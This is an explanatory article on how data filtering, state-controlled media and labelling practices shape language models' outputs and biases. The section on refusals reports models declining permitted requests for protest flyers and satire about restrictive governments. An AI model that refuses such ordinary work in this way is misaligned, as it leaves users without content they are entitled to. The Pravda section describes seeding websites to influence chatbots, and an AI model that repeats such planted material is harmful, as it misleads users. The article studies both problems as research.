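|---|---|
| English detection alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| These three and similar rules, as for RefinedWeb | 13% |
| The RefinedWeb rules, removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

### How the classifier scores a page

Apple researchers explain the scoring in *The data-quality illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025). If the classifier trains on equal numbers of admired texts and ordinary pages, and learns to separate them as well as possible, its score for a document x is

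s(x) = a(x) / (a(x) + w(x))

where a(x) is the probability of that document among the admired texts and w(x) is its probability on the ordinary web. A document that is equally likely in both scores 0.5, and one that is three times as likely among the admired texts scores 0.75. The developer then chooses a fraction k and keeps the documents whose scores are in the top k. If k is 10%, the cutoff is the score that 90% of pages fall below. Some developers, including GPT-3's, have instead sampled pages according to their scores, so that a low-scoring page still had a small chance.

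Because the score depends on a ratio, the highest-scoring pages may not be typical of the admired texts. Suppose biographies make up 10% of both the admired texts and the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the admired texts and 0.1% of the web. A typical biography scores 0.5 and a typical physics problem scores 0.91, even though the admired texts include ten times as many biographies.

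Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on filtered web text. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with most of the reference sets they tried as examples of good text, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference texts themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers concluded that these filters help by removing bad text rather than by finding text like the reference set.

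### How a rule about text changes who is represented

Suppose a community writes 100 of every 1,000 pages, and a filter passes 20% of its pages but 40% of everyone else's. The filter keeps 20 of the community's pages and 360 of the others, so the community's share falls from 10% to about 5% (20/380). This can happen even if the developer doesn't know the community exists. Its members may write less formally, or about subjects that the texts chosen as examples of quality rarely cover.

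A filter multiplies the odds that a page comes from the community by the ratio of the community's pass rate to that of other pages. Here the ratio is a half, so the odds fall from 1:9 to 1:18. A second filter with the same ratio would lower them to 1:36, making the community's share of the pages 2.7%.

A small difference in average scores matters more when the cutoff is strict. Suppose a community wrote 10% of the pages, and its average score is half a standard deviation below other people's. Suppose also that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that admits 50% of other people's pages admits 31% of the community's, which reduces its share to 6.4%. A cutoff that admits 2% of other people's pages admits only 0.5% of the community's, which reduces its share to 2.9%.

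### Which writing scores highly

The best-known evidence of this effect concerns OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the model's quality filter from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of high-quality text. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which they could match with census data on each school's area.

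Articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more educated or more urban areas. Each effect was small after the researchers controlled for the others. Doubling local home values, for example, was associated with a score one percentage point higher. The combined effect can be larger. The researchers estimate that a school in an entirely urban area where 70% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would average about 13 points more than a similar school in an entirely rural area where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools that used one website template.

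An article's subject affected its score more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. A filter like this could therefore favour some schools just because their students write about different things.

The filter's scores did not reflect factual accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had almost the same distribution of scores, and with more than 17,000 articles, even a modest difference would probably have shown up. Such a filter would not make up for reliable news that is missing because publishers block crawlers.

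Lucy and colleagues found similar preferences for certain topics in other filters. One of their classifiers used pages linked from Reddit as its examples of high quality. When they kept only the 10% of pages it scored highest, 32% of pages from news and media sites passed, as did 43% of pages by self-described game developers. Pages by estate agents and home inspectors did badly. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. Individuals' pages generally passed more often than organisations', and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product. Neither of these two results fits the idea that filters simply favour the powerful.

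### What the C4 blocklist removed

A blocklist can exclude a page for a single word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without its blocklist. The list, which originally kept rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, includes words such as "sex" and "porn". The researchers estimated which variety of English each page was in, using a statistical model based on tweets and census data.

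| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned races or ethnic groups. In small samples of removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

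The list was also more likely to exclude long pages, which have more chances to contain a forbidden word. The corpus sizes imply that removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and kept pages about 430.

The dialect figures are less certain than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of African American English to check C4 pages that the same statistical model had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found recognisable features of it in fewer than half. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so the 42% figure partly reflects the removal of pages that were not in the dialect.

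Still, more strictly filtered corpora contain less text in the dialect. Using the model's labels, Deas and colleagues found the dialect in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.03% in FineWeb. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, or about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share. Some of that drop may come from legitimately removing lists and spam. But the researchers also tested 16 filters directly, and most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in the dialect.

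A newer audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, raises similar concerns about gender. It examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. The share may be lower for flagged text in general, because the researchers included extra cases on which automated systems disagreed. Replacing a list with a toxicity classifier may not help, since the people who label its training data can mistake dialect for abuse.

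### Filters that copy a language model's ratings

Newer filters often use a language model's ratings instead of a set of admired texts. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, following written criteria. Running the large model on every page would take too much computing power, so the developers trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. The filter typically keeps pages rated 3 or higher.

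Written criteria make a filter's goal clearer, but style still affects the scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), a language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a cutoff of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of rejected pages passed after rewriting, depending on which of three classifiers scored them. The rewriting may also have changed some content, so these figures only approximate the effect of style.

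Part of the problem comes from the ratings that the classifiers are trained to reproduce. People who rated 100 pages by the same criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. However, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

Classifiers can also learn accidental features of their examples. In the school newspaper study, doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points. When Apple's researchers used a set of chatbot answers as their examples of good text, the classifier gave higher scores to short documents. A local history could therefore pass one quality filter and fail another because it is long.

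### A dialect penalty at every stage

Filters are one of several places where dialect can count against a text. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared how models handle the same content in African American English and standard American English.

The penalty starts before a model makes any predictions, because the software that splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) used on average 0.07 more tokens per word for the dialect. Nine base models then had a loss about 0.56 higher per token on dialect text, which means they typically gave the actual next token a little over half the probability they would have given it in standard English.

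Yang also calculated how each text would change a model's internal numbers during training. The changes from two versions of the same problem in different dialects had a similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. If content mattered most, the two versions should have changed the model in similar ways. The low similarity also suggests that a model cannot easily transfer what it learns from one version to the other. Randomly deleting 15% of a text's characters had almost the same effect as changing its dialect, so unfamiliar spelling may explain much of the result.

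Reward models were less consistent. Most scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small, and the scores tended to be higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for the dialect on planning problems. In the finished assistants, the dialect reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, more than random typing errors did.

Yang concludes that the penalty accumulates at every stage. Yang found unequal treatment at each stage but trained no models, so the study can't establish how much each stage adds. The mixed results for reward models also make a steady build-up less likely. The study didn't test quality filters either. A shortage of dialect text after filtering could explain some of the higher loss. Developers could check this by training otherwise identical models with and without a particular filter.

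Later training can also change how a model writes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports that the base version of OLMo 2 7B reproduced 41% of a user's informality, while the fine-tuned version reproduced 4% and the preference-trained version 1%. The base figure depends heavily on how the conversation was presented, since it was only 2% when the researchers formatted it as a transcript. The effect of preference training is better supported, because it reduced the match with informal users in all ten series of models they tested.

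### What filtering gains

Developers accept these drawbacks because filtering makes models more capable, and the difference can be large when computing power is limited. According to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), FineWeb-Edu's developers reported that a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data did better on three tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on unfiltered data. Speakers of every dialect benefit if a model gives more accurate answers.

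But these tests mostly ask exam-style questions in standard English, so a filter can raise the scores while making a model worse at understanding other kinds of writing. Apple's researchers got their best results on the school science test when they used that test's own questions as the filter's examples of good text. A high score may therefore show mainly that the filter selected text suited to the test.

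Filtering may become less useful as computing power grows. In experiments on a sample of 670 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models, after enough passes through the data, learned more from unfiltered text than from any of five filtered versions. But they project that training on the full crawl would overtake training on text selected by one standard set of filters only at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Their experiments mainly measured how well models predicted clean text, rather than whether the models produced abuse or falsehoods.

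Developers can keep some filters and drop others. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists in particular. Before training, a developer can also compare a filter's pass rates by dialect, region and subject on a labelled sample of pages, which costs far less than training a second model.

### Why political balance changes less

The share of documents labelled as African American English varied 200-fold among the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents varied much less. Ceron and colleagues, who used newer versions of Dolma and Dolmino, found ratios from about 1.7 to 2.5 across four pretraining corpora.

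A quality filter changes the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages only if the two pass at different rates. Two opposing newspaper columns about an election are likely to have similar subjects, lengths and styles, so they should get similar quality scores. But a writer's dialect and formal education affect the wording that filters measure.

Blogs supply a larger share of right-leaning text than of left-leaning text. Suppose they make up 60% of right-leaning pages and 40% of left-leaning ones, with newspapers supplying the rest, and a filter keeps 10% of blog posts and 50% of newspaper articles. The filter would keep 26% of right-leaning pages and 34% of left-leaning ones, so a left-to-right ratio of 2 to 1 would become about 2.6 to 1. Even a filter that keeps newspaper articles at five times the rate of blog posts would therefore shift the political balance only moderately.

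The school newspapers offer some evidence of such a shift, since their scores were lower in counties that voted more Republican (a correlation of −0.33). But an article's politics may differ from its county's vote, and Republican counties also tend to be more rural.

The similar ratios across corpora don't show whether filtering changes the political balance, because developers had already filtered or selected the text in all of them. Every filter could have shifted the ratio in the same direction. To test this, researchers would need to label unfiltered pages by political leaning and compare how many from each side pass the filters.

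## State-controlled media in training data

A government that controls its country's media can supply the news and remove the replies. When developers crawl the web in that country's language, they collect the government's news without the replies it removed. On the English-language web, writers on the left and right compete for space, and neither side can delete the other's pages.

### How a script loses its source

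China is the best-documented case. The Communist Party's Publicity Department writes some news stories itself, and party and commercial newspapers print them. Other websites copy the stories or reuse their phrases, and censors delete much of the criticism. State outlets don't depend on subscriptions, so they often leave their pages free to read, while many independent publishers charge readers or block AI crawlers.

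Suppose 100 newspapers print a government script that calls a new dam "a triumph", and 300 other sites copy the sentence without naming its source. Another 100 sites call the dam a disaster. Praise then makes up 80% of the pages, or 98% if censors remove 90 of the critical ones. Three quarters of the pages that praise the dam don't show that a government wrote the words. Unless developers tag each page with its source, a model trained on these pages learns that "a triumph" is the normal way to describe the dam.

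When a chatbot repeats a phrase from a state newspaper, its readers don't know the source, so they can't allow for the newspaper's bias as the newspaper's own readers can. The sociologist Brandon Stewart says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that models "separate the message from the messenger".

### Chinese state text in an open corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six linked studies that form the most thorough work on the subject. In the first, the researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for text from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi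 Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries approved news.

A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample and attributed 86% and 95% of even the weakest matches to copying rather than coincidence.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. The share was between 3% and 24% for pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but close to the overall rate for pages about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, although the researchers' list of these sites may have missed some. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

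CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates, but that does little to reduce this kind of repetition, because most of the matching pages share only some passages with the official article.

| Type of document | Share of Chinese documents |
|---|---|
| Shares text with state-coordinated articles | 1.64% |
| Comes from a Chinese government or court domain | 1.65% |
| Shares text with Chinese Wikipedia | 0.13% |
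| Comes from Wikipedia's own domain | 0.04% |

Waight and colleagues report about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That figure includes copies of state articles on any site, but counts Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia. When the researchers matched both by text, using collections of similar size, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of the corpus. They gave five models the first ten words of each and checked whether the models produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This comparison is demanding because the common phrases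 included standard disclaimers that appear on a great many web pages.

The test shows that the models had memorised the wording, but it does not show which sources the wording came from. One memorised phrase is a slogan about "the Four Consciousnesses" and "the Four Confidences", which a model could also learn from critics who quote it. The researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorised, so the models have probably memorised a much smaller share of state media as a whole.

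### An experiment with scripted news

Only the third study changed what a model was trained on. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media, and ordinary web pages that did not match any state-coordinated text. They then fine-tuned each copy in the same way in English.

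For 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a base model that had only the fine-tuning. A result of 50% would mean no difference. After 6,400 scripted articles, the earliest point the researchers measured, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the base model answered that it was. After 64,000 scripted articles, the copy called China a democratic country and referred to "people's democracy".

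All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so part of the change came from training on more Chinese text, but scripted news had the largest effect. The unscripted news covered similar topics in the same years, in articles of similar length, so those factors cannot explain the difference. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of censorship, which shaped much of the text in all three sets.

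This is causal evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but the effect in commercial models could be much smaller. The copies were trained on the scripted articles at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and with little other Chinese text to balance them. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are mixed with a huge amount of other material.

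The effect was strongest when the question was in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, both of which have writing systems that share some tokens with Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

The fourth study tested that prediction by asking GPT-3.5, in both languages, about China's leaders, institutions and political system. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each came from. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese.

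In a larger test with language models as judges, the larger models had the highest figures for China, at 88.2% for Claude Opus and 84.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for the UK or the US. An earlier study by Zhou and Zhang, described in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that GPT models took more pro-China positions on the US–China trade war when asked in Chinese.

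The fifth study repeated the test with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. Of these questions, 822 came from conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The study also found that when Chinese-language users raised politics with ChatGPT, half of their queries asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% asked for information or opinions. Students could therefore submit essays that contain a government's wording.

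The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language. Waight and colleagues asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

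The comparisons between languages are correlational. Chinese writers may be more positive about China than English-speaking writers are, whether or not the state scripts what they write, and developers may train their models differently in each language. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth and in how much they publish online. The researchers also asked about the US and China in all these languages and did not find the same pattern, which rules out the explanation that the models were simply more positive about every government in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

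Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six results. Together the studies make a strong case that state media influences commercial models, but they don't show how much of the difference between languages would remain without that influence. A smaller test on vaccination schedules suggests that public health bodies can influence answers in the same way, so this can happen without propaganda or any intention to influence AI.

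### Results for newer models

The researchers ran the original tests on commercial models between November 2023 and February 2025. They have since repeated several on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine models in the new language comparison were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

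The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. Its Chinese answers were the more favourable ones only 59% of the time. *Cross-Model Audit* compares models within each language and estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer are about 40 times those of the average model. A difference that large between models may come more from preferences added after pretraining than from web text.

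Press freedom and favourable answers were still negatively correlated in the newer models, at −0.89 across 38 countries, according to Messing, one of the *Nature* researchers. Unlike the original study, the new one left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the results for some models are based on a selected set of questions.

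Messing also reports that newer models completed far more of the state media phrases from memory, but part of that rise may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were instructed to continue the text without commentary and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. A reply now counts as correct if the right ending appears anywhere in it, so a longer reply has more chances to match. These changes don't affect the comparison within each model, where state media phrases were still completed at least as often as phrases from general web text.

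### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have found no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence language models. A pro-Russian operation called the Pravda network may be an exception. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. Some researchers therefore suspect that the sites are meant for chatbots, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

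In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard also claimed that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", as quoted in eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

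An article can affect a chatbot's answers through the training data or through a live web search. An article in the training data can influence answers for as long as people use that model, with no link to the source. An article found by search can affect an answer within hours of publication, but the chatbot will often cite the page, and the company can block the site without retraining the model.

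News coverage sometimes confused training data with search results. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which usually means pages found by search. When a chatbot repeats a falsehood, the repetition alone doesn't show whether it came from training data or search, but a link to a Pravda site suggests search.

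Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. From Manchester and Bern, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots mainly used such sites when reliable sources had published little on the subject, a gap known as a data void.

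The two tests used different questions, which could account for much of the difference between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, and some of these may have had little other coverage. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users see Russian disinformation. Thirteen prompts are also too few for a firm conclusion.

Other evidence fits the idea of information gaps. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also examined chatbots that cited Russian state media. According to a summary by Riddle, a site about Russia, questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin links far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees. The UTS article tested two of NewsGuard's false stories later in 2025, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both and linked to fact-checkers. By then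 fact-checkers had filled the gap, although the companies may also have changed their chatbots.

Gaps in reliable coverage and deliberate seeding can both help explain why chatbots repeat propaganda. A gap explains why a chatbot uses a bad source, but not why the source exists. A propagandist who wants to reach chatbots has good reason to write about subjects that others neglect. Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. Reliable publishers that block crawlers may unintentionally widen the gaps in coverage.

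None of this shows that Pravda articles have changed a model through training. If the Olmo 3 team had collected all 3.6 million, and all had been in English, they would have made up less than 0.04% of the 9.7 billion web documents left after removing duplicates. Many would have been removed as duplicates, since the network republishes other people's work. Chinese state text appears in 1.64% of a much smaller collection. But even a small share of the data could affect what a model says about an obscure subject, where a few pages could be most of what it reads. A memory test like the one in the *Nature* paper could help to settle this.

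### Refusals to criticise autocrats

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, July 2026) appears to show state influence on responses in English too. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders, sending every prompt in English from Australia. The models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, and 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities enforce laws against criticising them. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping.

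| Model | Refusals, five freer places | Refusals, five restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

This is consistent with the *Nature* findings, because the two projects measured different things. Waight and colleagues compared how favourable a model's answers were in two languages, while the Oversight Board counted refusals in one language. A model can describe a government unfavourably and still refuse to write a flyer against it.

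The Board's other results suggest that this happens. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support the freer governments, as one would expect if they had learned from critical English-language text. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments. But the reasoning in 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% of similar answers about the freer governments. That looks more like concern for protesters' safety than approval of their rulers, although a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it gave an answer.

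The Board could not determine what caused the refusals. State media in the training data is unlikely to be the main cause, because the prompts were in English and models that probably learned from much the same web pages behaved very differently, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from the same company. Laws against criticism don't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan enforces no such law, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer places.

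## Who labels the data and how disagreement is removed

The refusals that the Oversight Board counted may come from post-training rather than from web text. Developers rely on labels both in post-training and when they build filters. Labels are judgements that people or models attach to examples, such as whether a post is offensive. People often disagree about these judgements, but many datasets keep only one answer per example. Whose answer is kept depends on how the developer organises the labelling.

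### The steps of a labelling job

A developer who wants to train a filter for offensive posts must first write the question that labellers will answer, and small changes in its wording can change the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) had online workers judge tweets in African American English. Workers answered "yes" 26.9% of the time when asked whether a tweet offended them, and 42.5% of the time when asked whether it could offend anyone. A developer who trains on answers to the second question will get a stricter filter.

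The developer then writes guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested their effect by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. Average agreement was 74% in the group asked whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, 72.5% in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 94% in the group given detailed rules. The detailed rules made the labels consistent but not neutral, because the third group was applying the beliefs of whoever wrote the rules.

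Next the developer recruits labellers, and so chooses whose sense of offence the labels will reflect. Labellers often come from websites where people do small tasks for pay. Three quarters of the workers in the 2019 study were white. Some researchers look for relevant experience instead. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at women journalists.

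Several people, often only three or five, then label each post. With so few, a real disagreement can go unnoticed. If 60% of people find a post offensive and 40% do not, three labellers chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time.

Finally, the developer merges the labels into one, usually by majority vote, though a cautious developer might decide that one complaint is enough. If 10% of people find a post offensive, a majority of five labellers will call it offensive about 1% of the time, but at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time. The choice of rule depends on whether the developer thinks it worse to remove a harmless post or to leave up a hurtful one.

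### What a majority vote removes

Suppose again that 60% of the pool finds a post offensive. If an odd number n of people, drawn at random from the pool, vote on it, the chance that the final label is "offensive" is

P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For five labellers this gives about 68%, and for 25 it gives about 85%.

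Developers ask several people to label the same item because, on a question of fact, the majority is usually more likely to be right than one person. If each labeller independently has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, a majority vote of 25 will be right about 85% of the time. But if 40% of people don't find a post offensive, they have not made a mistake, and their view appears in the final labels less often as the developer asks more people.

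The change carries over to the trained filter because a classifier learns the proportions in its labels, much as a language model learns the proportions in its corpus. A filter trained on individual labels for many posts like this one would give "offensive" a probability of about 60%, while one trained on the majority votes of 25 people would give about 85%.

The labels also depend on which groups the annotators come from. Suppose members of one group call a post offensive 70% of the time and members of another do so 30% of the time. If the pool is split evenly between the two groups, on average 50% of the labels will be "offensive". If 80% of the pool comes from the first group, the figure rises to 62% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). Taking a majority vote widens the gap between the two pools.

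| Labels per post | Pool with 60% offended | 80/20 pool (62% offended) | Even pool (50% offended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 72% | 50% |
| 25 | 85% | 89% | 50% |
| 101 | 98% | 99% | 50% |

Hiring more labellers from a lopsided pool therefore makes the labels look more certain without making them more representative.

### Dialect and the attitudes of labellers

In 2019, Sap and colleagues examined 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to have labelled it offensive, with a correlation of 0.42. They then trained a classifier on these labels. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English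 associated with white Americans.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the workers were unfair, because the dataset's builders found tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database. But in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five labelled sets of tweets, and all five tended to mark tweets in the dialect as abusive more often.

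An experiment in the study by Sap and colleagues gives better evidence that labellers contribute to the problem. They showed the same 1,351 tweets to separate groups of workers. With no information about dialect, 42.5% of answers said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. The context therefore changed the workers' judgements, though the researchers point out that some workers may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

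A second project, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), compared labellers' beliefs with their ratings. The researchers had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. One set of questions measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, which the researchers call racist beliefs. People who scored higher on it rated anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist (a correlation of 0.53).

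Some of this link may come from overlap between the two measures. One of the five anti-Black posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the beliefs the questions measured. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist.

The same study found weaker results for dialect. Raters' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating posts in African American English as racist, and no attitude was significantly linked to rating them as offensive. Black and white raters did not differ significantly either, although only 13% of raters were Black.

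In the project's other study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, with small coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21. Swearing may explain part of this difference. Unlike the dialect posts in the first study, these could also contain swearwords, and conservatives in the first study had rated swearing as more offensive even in posts without the dialect.

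Commercial filters can reproduce such views. The researchers compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter from Google's parent company. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which such a filter scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

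### Telling mistakes from real disagreement

A labeller who disagrees with the others may have misread the post, pressed the wrong button or formed a different view. The developer can check factual answers against the evidence, but a dissenting label on a question of values is an error only if the labeller would change it after looking again.

Detailed guidelines make labelling questions more factual, for example by asking whether a post contains a word on a list instead of whether it is hateful, which is a value judgement. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one written rule, from descriptive labelling, in which people give their own views. In prescriptive work, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. In descriptive work, it may be a mistake or the information the developer wants.

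One way to tell real disagreement from labelling errors is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 sentence pairs, and explain each label. The annotators later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. A label with no valid explanation counted as an error, and conflicting labels counted as real disagreement if each had a valid explanation. GPT-4 was the best automatic method at finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

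Another way to tell careless slips from real differences of view is to look for patterns, since real differences should recur while slips should be scattered. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed the same labels and found that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between annotators, with some pairs consistently agreeing and others consistently diverging. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found that the annotators differed in how often they used each label. However, a consistent pattern does not prove that a view is valid, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will also repeat the same mistake.

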